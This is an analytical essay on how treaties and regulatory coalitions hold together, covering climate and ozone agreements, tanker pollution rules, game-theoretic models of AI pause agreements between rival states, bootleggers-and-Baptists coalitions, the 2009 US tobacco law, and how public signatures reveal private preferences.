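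They also find that governments can undo a weak target by choosing who carries it out. If a treaty counts only half of the damage to members, each member government can appoint a minister who cares twice as much about damage. The members then make the full joint effort, and participation is as low as before. But if the ministers also decide whether to join, a sufficiently weak treaty can attract every country and still produce the result the governments consider best. The benefit of weak targets therefore depends on who decides whether to join and who sets policy afterwards, a distinction missing from models with one decision-maker per country.

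### When broad agreements change little

High membership and good compliance can also mean that an agreement requires nothing new. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In the ten-actor example, a treaty that required 1 unit of effort from each member would have ten members and perfect compliance, but total effort would remain at 10.

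Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reported that only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had not joined the 1992 climate convention, and that compliance was perfect. But the convention did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5%, and the United States stayed out. Canada joined, but its 2005 emissions were about 30% above its target.

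Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a later article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), that a small group of committed states can achieve deeper cooperation by setting the terms first and admitting others later. If the original five actors, with their different ideal points, set up an organisation together and vote by majority, they will adopt C's ideal point of 40. If D and E set it up with a standard of 80 and require their consent for later changes, C must accept 80 or stay out. C will join if membership is worth at least 40 to it, which is the distance between 80 and its ideal point.

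Starting with a small group of members requires a benefit they can withhold from outsiders, such as access to their markets. In the model of shared effort, the founders have nothing to withhold, and the more effort they make, the more comfortable it is to stay outside. Starting small therefore suits a trade bloc with safety rules better than a pact to reduce a danger that threatens everyone. Where members can't exclude outsiders from the benefits, a broad agreement with moderate duties may achieve more, provided those duties exceed what members would have done anyway.

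### What keeps a larger group together

A member that considers leaving has to predict how the others will respond. The three-member result assumes they stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe an alternative in which countries anticipate that one departure may cause others. Suppose five of the ten actors have joined and make the full joint effort, so each member gets 17.5. If one leaves, the remaining four do not form a stable agreement, so another leaves too. The first leaver ends up with 15.5 outside a three-member agreement, which is less than it would have had by staying. By the same reasoning, eight members can also form a stable agreement. But ten cannot, because a member could leave expecting eight to remain.

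Members also differ in what they gain and what effort costs them, and these differences can produce larger coalitions without much more effort. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw in which a large coalition is stable only if it includes countries that value their emissions highly and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute little after joining.

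The members of a three-actor agreement could pay a fourth actor to join. In the ten-actor example, the newcomer would lose 1.5 by joining, while each existing member would gain 2.5. If each existing member paid 0.5, the newcomer would break even and the others would still gain 2 each. But an existing member would then get 13.5 by staying and 15.5 by leaving, if the other three continued. Payments can therefore increase membership if the payers are committed to staying, but Finus points out that assuming this commitment partly assumes away the problem. Each member may also wait for the others to pay.

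The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used payments successfully. A 1990 amendment created a fund through which rich countries pay poorer members' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. He also notes that conditions were unusually favourable, because replacing the chemicals was cheap compared with the harm they caused, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements.

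**Trade restrictions.** A charge for leaving can hold members in place, and Grabisch and colleagues find that it can enlarge the stable coalition. In the ten-actor example, it would have to be 1.5 to keep four members and 31.5 to keep all ten. But a charge for leaving gives outsiders no new reason to join, unlike a benefit that only members receive. Suppose each member gains g from trade with every other member, and outsiders lose that trade. The gain from staying becomes:

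(k − 1) × (g + (3 − k)/2)

Up to 3 + 2g members can then join, so all ten will join if g is 3.5. Each new member also makes membership more valuable to the others.

But the members must be willing to carry out the threat. If they excluded one of ten actors, each of the other nine would lose 3.5 in trade. The Montreal Protocol banned trade with non-members in the regulated chemicals and in products containing them. Barrett argues that countries believed the threat because the ban would also help members, by preventing production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members never had to impose the ban. They had also planned to extend it to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, but dropped the idea when experts found it unworkable. Trade restrictions to enforce a climate treaty would face that difficulty much more often, because making two identical products can cause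 very different emissions.

Kyoto's penalty for non-compliance was much weaker. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could insist on a generous limit for that period before agreeing to it, or exceed its limit again. Members could also suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits, but that would change the permit price and harm some members that had complied. The World Trade Organization's remedy is easier to use because a member can act alone and punish only the violator. In 2003, the United States withdrew its illegal steel tariffs when the European Union was about to impose tariffs on American goods in response.

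Barrett warns that stronger penalties can also weaken the rules, because members who expect real punishment may insist on easier rules to avoid it. A treaty has to secure participation, compliance and a real change in behaviour, and improving one often makes another harder to achieve.

**Participation clauses.** Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Suppose the ten actors sign a treaty that requires the full joint effort but lapses unless all ten join. Each gets 50 by joining and 9.5 if the treaty fails, so nobody wants to stay out. If one actor refuses anyway, the other nine get 9.5 each without a treaty but 41.5 each if they go ahead together, so they have good reason to write a new treaty without the clause. The actor that refused would then get 81.5. A participation clause therefore works best when the others would find it hard to negotiate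 a replacement.

A minimum-participation clause can also give reluctant countries bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if its members included industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew, the treaty needed most of the other industrialised countries to join. Canada and Japan demanded and got generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. Barrett attributes their demands to fear that industry would move to countries without emission limits, but the clause probably made those demands harder to refuse.

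In experiments, people seem more willing to reject partial agreements than the model predicts. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl had groups of four decide whether to form an organisation whose members must contribute fully to a common fund. It took effect only if everyone who joined then agreed. Three members were enough to gain from an organisation when each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every person, and two were enough when it returned 0.65. Yet most of the organisations that took effect had all four members, because people often rejected smaller ones that would have let someone free-ride. A refusal to go ahead without everyone may therefore be a credible threat among a few people who resent free-riding, but ministers of nine countries with 41.5 at stake might behave differently.

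A known danger point can work much like a participation clause, because each contribution may decide whether the group succeeds. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with 400 people in groups of ten, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Participants could make pledges and then contribute money to prevent a large loss. Most groups prevented it when they knew exactly how much was needed, but they almost always failed when they knew only a range.

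### Rules for oil tankers

The rules for oil tankers show how the choice of what to regulate can affect compliance. Until the 1950s, tankers commonly filled some empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability, washed out others, and dumped the oily water before reaching port. Only about 0.4% of the cargo stayed in the tanks, but that came to 400 tons per voyage on an average tanker, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). Tankers discharged a million tons or more each year.

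The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, regulates oil pollution from tankers in two ways. Outside protected areas, a tanker may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage, which is about 98% less than the usual 0.4%. MARPOL also requires equipment that keeps oil out of the water. Large tankers built after 1982 must have both *segregated ballast tanks*, which carry only seawater, and *crude oil washing* systems, which clean cargo tanks with oil instead of water.

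| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Careful procedures could save $17,000 of oil per voyage | Segregated tanks cost $5 million per ship and $1,500 per voyage |
| Ways to detect a violation | Aircraft and ships at sea, or suspiciously clean tanks at a loading port | Inspection during construction or in any port |
| Possible response | Prosecution, in some cases only by the country where the ship was registered | Prosecution, or detention of the ship |

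Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the limits could give the same protection at lower cost. Oil companies supported the limits, while most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners had strong financial reasons to break either, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules. This is unusually good evidence for research on treaties, because comparisons between treaties also compare different problems and members.

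Even if careful procedures saved money, captains still needed a rule, probably because the savings went to other people. Oil companies owned much of the cargo and wanted independent tanker owners to conserve it, but a tanker owner who did the extra work did not necessarily keep the oil saved. A captain far from shore was also unlikely to be caught. In *Accidental Versus Operational Oil Spills from Shipping in the Baltic Sea*, Hassler similarly notes that it is hard to monitor what crews do during a voyage. By contrast, an inspector in port can easily see whether a ship has the right tanks.

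Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the equipment rules could also spread by themselves. Suppose a tanker owner uses ten ports and would lose $1 million over the life of the ship for each port closed to it. If segregated tanks cost $5 million, the owner will install them once more than five ports require them. A port risks losing traffic if it introduces the requirement early, but it risks very little once most tankers have the equipment. So each port and each ship that adopts the rule gives others more reason to do so. In the model of shared effort, by contrast, a larger membership makes staying out more tempting.

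Someone still had to get enough ports and owners past that point. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how the United States, which had stronger environmental preferences and more power than Britain, replaced it as the leading advocate of tanker rules. The United States proposed double hulls, and shipping states accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid this even more expensive requirement. They were responding to a worse fallback, as C did when it voted for a standard of 60. Even a rule that is easy to check may therefore need a powerful sponsor before it can spread.

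Equipment rules can lock owners into one technology and prevent them from finding a cheaper solution. They also help only if the equipment prevents the harm, as a separate ballast tank does by keeping seawater away from oil. If a rule required a company to own safety equipment but the company could switch it off, the rule would again depend on monitoring the company's behaviour.

### Agreements between AI powers

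Several recent papers apply this reasoning to agreements on advanced AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips with built-in mechanisms that could prove how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. In their model, two powers have agreed to restrict AI development, and each can secretly break the agreement. Once the other side notices a violation, both race without restrictions.

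Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the first violator's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement is stable when:

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie's main example has a U of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Neither side would then break the agreement unless it had at least a 74% chance of winning. They consider such confidence unlikely if inspectors can detect violations quickly, because the other side could soon catch up. Different values give quite different results:

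| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe (d) | Agreement is stable if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If winning is worth three times as much as cooperation, even an evenly matched race is tempting. The assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe also makes cooperation look more stable, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% in their example would fall to 68%. They also make one error that understates stability. They write that cooperation is stable whatever the violator's chances of winning if d exceeds 1/U, but the condition above gives 1 − 1/U. For a U of 1.5, the risk must exceed one third, not two thirds.

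The model is also relevant to choosing which kind of chip to use. Chips that only reveal violations let the other side respond quickly, but both sides keep the computing power to start an immediate race. Chips that block violations are safer while they work, but a country that gets around the block could gain a large lead while its rival's chips still enforce the rules.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, ask whether two rival states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Applied to two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

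| Assumptions | Both can keep a mutual pause if catastrophe costs at least | A state pauses even if its rival races if catastrophe costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, speed matters a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, speed matters less | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 0.3, speed matters a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| As in the first row, but racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

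Between the two thresholds in each row, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the stag hunt. Each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause can serve a state's own interests, and that growing concern about AI makes this more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. These are evidence that people worry about the danger, but not that governments think the danger outweighs the benefit of winning by as much as a pause requires.

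"Pausing" also has an unusual meaning in this model, because if both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. The model therefore fits a choice between a careful race and a reckless one better than it fits a long halt in which nobody builds the technology. A pause that only reduced the risk would be less attractive.

Both models have only two players, so they can't show what a third country would do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treat third countries as a central problem. They estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries might allow a couple of years before someone else did. Their draft treaty would ban the largest training runs and have inspectors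 monitor big concentrations of AI chips. The United States and China would lead, and would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, or pressure them with sanctions.

In the model of shared effort, an outsider merely does less than the members, but here a single capable outsider could defeat a halt. Complete participation is therefore more important, though capable members may also be less willing to leave if they expect the whole agreement to collapse afterwards. Countries that could not build superintelligence soon have less influence on the result and less reason to accept inspections, so their participation would depend more on the benefits and sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect a determined coalition led by the two powers to be strong enough to bring these countries in, but do not model whether its members would keep paying for sanctions if a major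 trading partner refused to join.

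## Coalitions whose members have different reasons

Countries that joined a treaty on superintelligence would do so for different reasons. Some would fear the technology, while others would want access to AI infrastructure or hope to avoid sanctions. Many safety rules also have supporters with different motives, which can affect whether a rule passes and what it requires.

### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

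In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. Two members of a safety committee might both support a limit on exposure to a factory chemical, one because they think workers have a right to clean air and the other because they think sick workers cost more than ventilation. They don't need to resolve their disagreement about rights as long as they discuss only the limit.

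People can agree on abstract words while disagreeing about what the words require. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives the examples of freedom of speech and equality under the law, and argues that such agreements are crucial to making constitutions. A committee reaches this kind of agreement if it requires "reasonable" protection from a chemical without setting a limit. This postpones the argument about the limit, whereas agreeing on a number lets members avoid arguing about principles.

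*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes a coalition in which one partner wants to make money. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition. Yandle had worked as a government economist and expected industry to resist costly rules, but he found that some firms were afraid of losing them. Regulators also had reasons to like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

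Baptists and bootleggers want the same rule, so neither has to trust the other to keep a promise, as members who trade votes on two clauses must. The Baptists give politicians a reason for the rule that they can state in public. The bootleggers would find it hard to supply one, but they may have money and a strong interest in the result.

### What a firm can gain from a costly rule

Suppose a safety standard would cost a large firm 5, and the firm would gain customers worth 8 if its only rival closed.

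| What happens | Cost of complying | Gain from the rival's customers | Net gain to the large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large firm adopts the standard alone | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| The standard binds both firms and the rival closes | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| The standard binds both firms and the rival survives | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The large firm would never adopt the standard alone, but it gains 3 from a rule that drives out its rival. If the rival might survive, the firm should support the rule only if the chance of the rival closing is greater than 5/8.

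The rival doesn't have to close for the large firm to gain. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. A rule that raises the small firms' costs makes them produce less, so the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change in costs, this happens when:

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) / (rise in the firm's average cost) > 1 + e / ((1 − s) × f)

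Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's share of the market. The other two terms measure responses to a price rise of 1%: e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases, and f is the percentage by which the small firms increase their output. If f is 1, the rivals' costs must rise by more than these multiples of the dominant firm's own increase:

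| Dominant firm's market share | Customers buy the same amount at any price (e = 0) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |

The strategy works best when customers will keep buying at a higher price. It works less well for a firm that already has most of the market, because its few rivals have little influence on the price.

Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it. They conclude that society is worse off when a strategy raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive. But they count only firms' profits and benefits to customers. A safety rule may also prevent injuries to other people, so it can raise rivals' costs and still be worth adopting.

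A commercial motive can change what is possible in the five-actor example. Suppose that A, whose ideal point is 10, is a large firm, and that a standard of 35 or more would drive out a rival whose customers are worth 25 to A.

| Standard | A's loss from strictness | A's gain from the rival's exit | A's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (present rule) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 35 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
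| 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 45 | 35 | 25 | 10 |

A's preferences are no longer single-peaked. It likes 35 as much as 10 and prefers both to anything in between. Under unanimity, A used to block every increase above 20, but now all five actors will accept any standard from 35 to 40. If A makes the proposal, it will choose 35, which is just strict enough to remove its rival. If four votes are enough, B, C, D and E can adopt 40 without A, so they have no reason to offer A anything.

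### Exporters who already meet a strict rule

A firm that already complies with a standard has even more reason to want it applied to every firm. Yandle mentions a provision of Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in England to have the same dimensions as London cloth. London's weavers could keep working as before while weavers elsewhere had to change.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that international trade can produce the same result. Vogel and Kagan's *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002) summarises the argument, known as the "California effect". Firms that want to sell in a large, rich market have to meet its strict rules. Once they have redesigned their products, they would like their own country to adopt similar rules, so that their products for the two markets can differ less. They may also gain an advantage over domestic rivals that haven't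 adapted. They often ally with campaign groups that want the stricter rules for other reasons.

In the earlier example, an exporter that had already paid the 5 would gain the full 8 if its rival closed and lose nothing if the rival survived. It could therefore support the rule without estimating how likely the rival was to close.

In the 1980s, the German public and German carmakers had different reasons to favor stricter European emission standards. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) reports that the public was worried about acid rain, and that Germany pressed the European Community to adopt stricter standards. German carmakers already made cars that could comply, because they exported many to the United States, where the rules were stricter. Stricter European rules therefore gave them an advantage over some European competitors, at least for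 a while.

Perkins and Neumayer also tested the idea on a large sample of developing countries. Countries that exported cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Foreign investment in a country's car industry also made stricter standards more likely. Earlier studies of trade in general produced mixed results, perhaps because they included trade with countries that had lax rules and trade in industries the rules didn't affect. The new results fit Vogel's account better, but they don't show that exporters lobbied for the rules. A government might copy a trading partner's standard without pressure from firms.

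The effect also has limits. Vogel and Kagan cite Miles Kahler's point that the large market must prefer the stricter rule, which it does not always do in areas such as finance. The savings from similar rules must also exceed the extra cost of production.

### The US tobacco law of 2009

In June 2009, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette company, supported the law, as did major public health groups. Rival tobacco companies and some health advocates opposed it.

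Philip Morris had once opposed such regulation too. When the FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them in March 2000, and soon afterwards Philip Morris announced that it favoured regulation.

McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) draws on about 3,000 internal documents that Philip Morris had to release after a legal settlement. In public, the company said it wanted predictable rules, but a senior executive told its board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris look like a normal, legitimate corporation. In a poll the company commissioned in 2001, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought regulation was inevitable and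 expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write milder rules than a later Democratic one.

These documents cover reputation and lawsuits more than rivals' costs, but competition did matter. An internal memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* predicted that other tobacco companies would oppose regulation, giving Philip Morris a chance to stand out as a "good corporate citizen". Rivals' opposition was therefore useful to Philip Morris even if the law did not raise their costs. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) adds that any FDA law would tend to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led.

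The health groups wanted a regulator with power over the contents and marketing of cigarettes and, according to Glantz and colleagues, believed they could get one only by compromising with the industry. The table compares the company's aims, as McDaniel and Malone describe them, with the law that Congress passed.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2000 and 2001 | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|---|
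| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | Let the FDA require reductions, but not to zero |
| Ingredients | No changes that would make cigarettes taste unappealing | Banned many flavours, but not menthol, and let the FDA restrict harmful ingredients |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required large picture warnings on the front and back |
| Advertising | Limits on advertising that children see, but not on marketing seen mainly by adults | Restored the FDA's 1996 limits on marketing to young people and let it restrict other advertising |
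| State rules | Keep an override of state rules from 1965 | Ended the override for advertising, but imposed one on product standards and labelling |

Philip Morris lost on warnings and on much of the advertising question. In 2000 its chief lobbyist threatened to kill any bill that repealed the 1965 override, but the company later endorsed a law that removed part of it. The campaign group PR Watch claimed in *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* that the proposed rules gave the company many, and probably most, of the measures it preferred. The final law does seem to have given it many of them, but it is harder to argue that it gave the company most.

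The health groups made other concessions. Cigarettes on sale by 15 February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval, while most new products did. The FDA could not ban cigarettes altogether. The tobacco industry also received three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues thought that stopping the FDA from eliminating nicotine or banning cigarettes did the industry little long-term good, but they objected strongly to the committee seats. In 2006 a federal judge had found that tobacco companies used their places on an earlier government group to influence and obstruct research on smoking.

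Critics also worried that smokers would take FDA regulation as a sign that cigarettes can be safe. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports company research in which 63% of the public felt that regulation would lead people to believe this. To prevent this, the law barred companies from suggesting to consumers that the FDA endorsed their products. Glantz and colleagues doubted that this restriction would survive a free-speech challenge.

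The law itself banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate, but lawsuits have kept the picture warnings off cigarette packs. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, the FDA proposed nine warnings in 2011, cigarette companies challenged them as a violation of free speech, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. The FDA issued 11 new warnings in 2020, but further lawsuits delayed those too. The latest postponement came in December 2022, more than 13 years after the law passed.

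### Did the company make the law possible or weaken it?

A commercial partner can help pass a rule and also weaken it. Showing that the partner's help was necessary requires evidence that the rule would have failed without it. Evidence that the partner skewed the rule in its own favor would include clauses that benefit the partner without making anyone safer, and a realistic alternative without those clauses.

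Some evidence suggests that Philip Morris's support was necessary. In 1998 the Senate failed to pass a stricter tobacco bill. In 2004 a bill that the company supported won a majority in the Senate, but the House did not accept it. The company continued to support regulation for the next five years, so its support alone can't explain why Congress finally acted in 2009. Glantz and colleagues stress the change in the political climate after the 2008 election. They argue that advocates had negotiated the main terms when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and should have asked for more once that changed. In terms of the five-actor example, the advocates may have kept making concessions for A's vote after they had enough votes without it.

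Glantz and colleagues also point out that Congress banned smoking on airline flights despite fierce opposition from the tobacco industry. This shows that health groups could sometimes win without a tobacco company's support. But a ban on smoking in aircraft restricts the industry much less than a regulator with power over every cigarette would, so the comparison is imperfect.

There is better evidence that commercial interests affected particular clauses. The exemption for existing products protected established brands from a test that new ones had to pass. In terms of the earlier example, it resembles a rule that costs the rival 5 and the large firm nothing. The exemption also had a practical purpose, since requiring approval for every cigarette already on sale could have amounted to a temporary ban. The exception for menthol is harder to justify on health grounds. The law banned flavours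 that few adults used but left menthol, which was in about 70% of the cigarettes that African Americans smoked, for the FDA to consider later.

The internal documents show that Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model legislation and that the company gave members of Congress wording for bills while trying to hide its support for two of the bills. Lobbyists for its parent company circulated summaries of the later bill before its sponsors introduced it in 2007, according to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*. This is strong evidence that the company had access to lawmakers, but weaker evidence that it controlled the result, because the final law contained picture warnings that the company had opposed.

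Without internal documents, motives are much harder to identify. Sturm (2006) notes that voters usually know less than government agencies about the scientific evidence for a product rule. A rule that treats all firms alike on paper can cost foreign firms more than domestic ones, as with the European ban on hormone-treated beef. A sincere health measure and a disguised trade barrier can therefore look the same.

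Finding a firm that gains from a rule proves little, because almost every rule helps someone. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by another former regulator, calls the pattern universal. If so, a bootlegger's support doesn't show whether a rule is good or bad. This would apply to cigarette makers and to AI developers accused of trying to shut out rivals. A better test is whether an alternative rule would give the same protection with less harm to competitors. If the firm opposes the alternative, its support for the original rule probably depends on that harm.

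### When the partners separate

Partners who support a rule for different reasons often disagree about enforcement. Baptists want all Sunday alcohol sales to stop, but bootleggers only need the legal sellers to close. If the police also arrest bootleggers, the Baptists gain more from the law and the bootleggers gain less.

Vague wording in a standard can hide a disagreement among its supporters until someone has to apply the standard. In 2001, Philip Morris wanted to prevent the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable. Four leading health groups objected that companies could cite even a small fall in smoking after the FDA changed an ingredient as proof that cigarettes had become unpalatable. The company replied that the FDA could remove harmful substances as long as the taste was "not significantly altered", which left open how much change was significant. If both sides had accepted this phrase,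 they could have had the same argument over every new limit.

The five-actor example shows why partners might still choose vague wording. Suppose a text requires "reasonable" strictness, which a regulator will later interpret as either 35 or 70. A sees a 90% chance of 35, while E is equally confident of 70. A still gains 25 if its rival closes.

| | Present rule of 20 | Clear standard of 40 | Vague text, as each expects it to work | Vague text applied at 35 | Vague text applied at 70 |
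|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's net loss | 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 35 |
| E's loss | 70 | 50 | 23.5 | 55 | 20 |

Both prefer the vague text to a clear standard of 40, although they can't both be right about which number the regulator will choose. If the regulator chooses 70, A is worse off than under the old rule and has reason to go to court or seek repeal. If the regulator chooses 35, E is disappointed but still prefers the new rule to the old one. A, the commercial partner, is therefore more likely to turn against the rule, while E, the campaigner, is more likely to demand a stricter version.

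The 2009 law uses wording of this kind when it requires the FDA to consider whether a product standard is technically achievable and whether it would create significant demand for contraband. Glantz and colleagues expected these phrases to lead to years of lawsuits. The requirement for picture warnings was clearly worded, but the companies still challenged the warnings under the Constitution. The chief executive of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, had endorsed the bill in a letter that also expressed free-speech reservations about parts of it. A supporter can endorse a bill and keep its objections, but a national body can't attach conditions to a yes vote on an ISO draft.

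A coalition can also break when the rule stops being profitable for one of its members. The large firm in the earlier example gains its rival's customers once the rival closes. If it must then keep spending money to comply, it will want to weaken the rule unless the rule also keeps out new competitors. Yandle lists other changes that can turn protected firms against regulation, including new technology, population movements and unexpected changes in costs. AT&T, for example, had a protected monopoly in telephone service, but regulation kept it out of new fields that its own inventions had helped create. When those fields began to offer better prospects than the telephone monopoly, the protection became less valuable to AT&T.

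## Public support and private preference

Altria's chief executive endorsed the 2009 tobacco bill but expressed reservations about parts of it. Most endorsements include no reservations, and supporters with very different aims can sign the same text. To predict how a coalition will behave when someone tries to enforce or tighten its standard, an observer has to work out how much each signatory wanted that standard.

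### What a signature reveals

Suppose 40% of the firms in an industry are keen on a safety standard and the rest are reluctant, but all of them sign it because refusing would look bad. An observer who sees a firm's signature should still think there is a 40% chance that the firm is keen. An action is evidence of a firm's private preference only if keen and reluctant firms take it at different rates.

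Now suppose that keen firms take a costly early step, such as admitting outside inspectors before any rule requires it, with a probability of 0.8. Reluctant firms take it with a probability of 0.2. The chance that a firm that takes the step is keen is:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

| What the observer sees | Share of keen firms that do this | Share of reluctant firms that do this | Chance that the firm is keen |
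|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a standard that everyone signs | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Takes the early step | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Doesn't take the early step | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| Takes two such steps, each decided separately | 64% | 4% | 91% |
| Refuses a standard that almost everyone signs | 1% | 10% | 6% |

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why such a step can distinguish keen firms from reluctant ones. The step has to cost reluctant firms more. Suppose a reputation for being keen is worth 10 to any firm, and inspections cost a keen firm 4 and a reluctant one 14. Only keen firms will admit inspectors. If public pressure raises the value of the reputation to 15, reluctant firms will admit them too, and the step will no longer distinguish the two. Pressure can therefore lead more firms to take the step while making it weaker evidence that they are keen.

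Votes between two options have a similar limit. In the five-actor example, any actor whose ideal point is above 30 prefers a standard of 40 to the current rule of 20, so C and E vote the same way although their ideal points are 50 apart. A second vote, between 40 and 70, would separate them, because only actors with ideal points above 55 would choose 70.

Two public statements about AI worked much like these two votes. The first, in 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second, in 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigned for the second statement, compares the two in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). People who want to build superintelligence safely and people who want to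 stop the race to build it both signed the first statement, as did the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the second, and none did.

A refusal to sign, like a signature, can be hard to interpret. Tegmark reports that an employee of a leading company would have signed in 2025 but feared for his career. In the discussion below the post, an OpenAI employee said they did not sign because the statement was vague and a ban could drive development into secrecy. Another person, who had signed in 2023, accepted the 2025 statement's condition about safety but not the one about public support. Anyone who measured support by counting signatures would class all three as opponents of the ban.

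### Concealed preferences and sudden shifts

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied people like the frightened employee. He called misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure *preference falsification*. In his account, people choosing a public position consider its effect on the outcome, other people's reactions and the value of speaking honestly. One person can rarely change the outcome, so the choice usually depends on the other two. Like the northern Democrats in 1956, people may take the position that is easiest to defend to those around them.

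Many people will speak openly once enough others have done so. Suppose ten employees all want to sign a statement, but each waits until a certain number of colleagues have signed.

| Number of colleagues each employee waits for | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In the first row, one person signs and everyone else keeps waiting. In the second, one employee is slightly braver, and each signature leads another person to sign. The two groups have the same private preference and almost the same courage, but an observer counting signatures would think the first group opposed the statement and the second supported it.

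Kuran used an example of this kind in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He cites a survey taken a few months after the fall of the Berlin Wall in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. If people conceal their preferences from one another, even those who want a change can't see how close it is.

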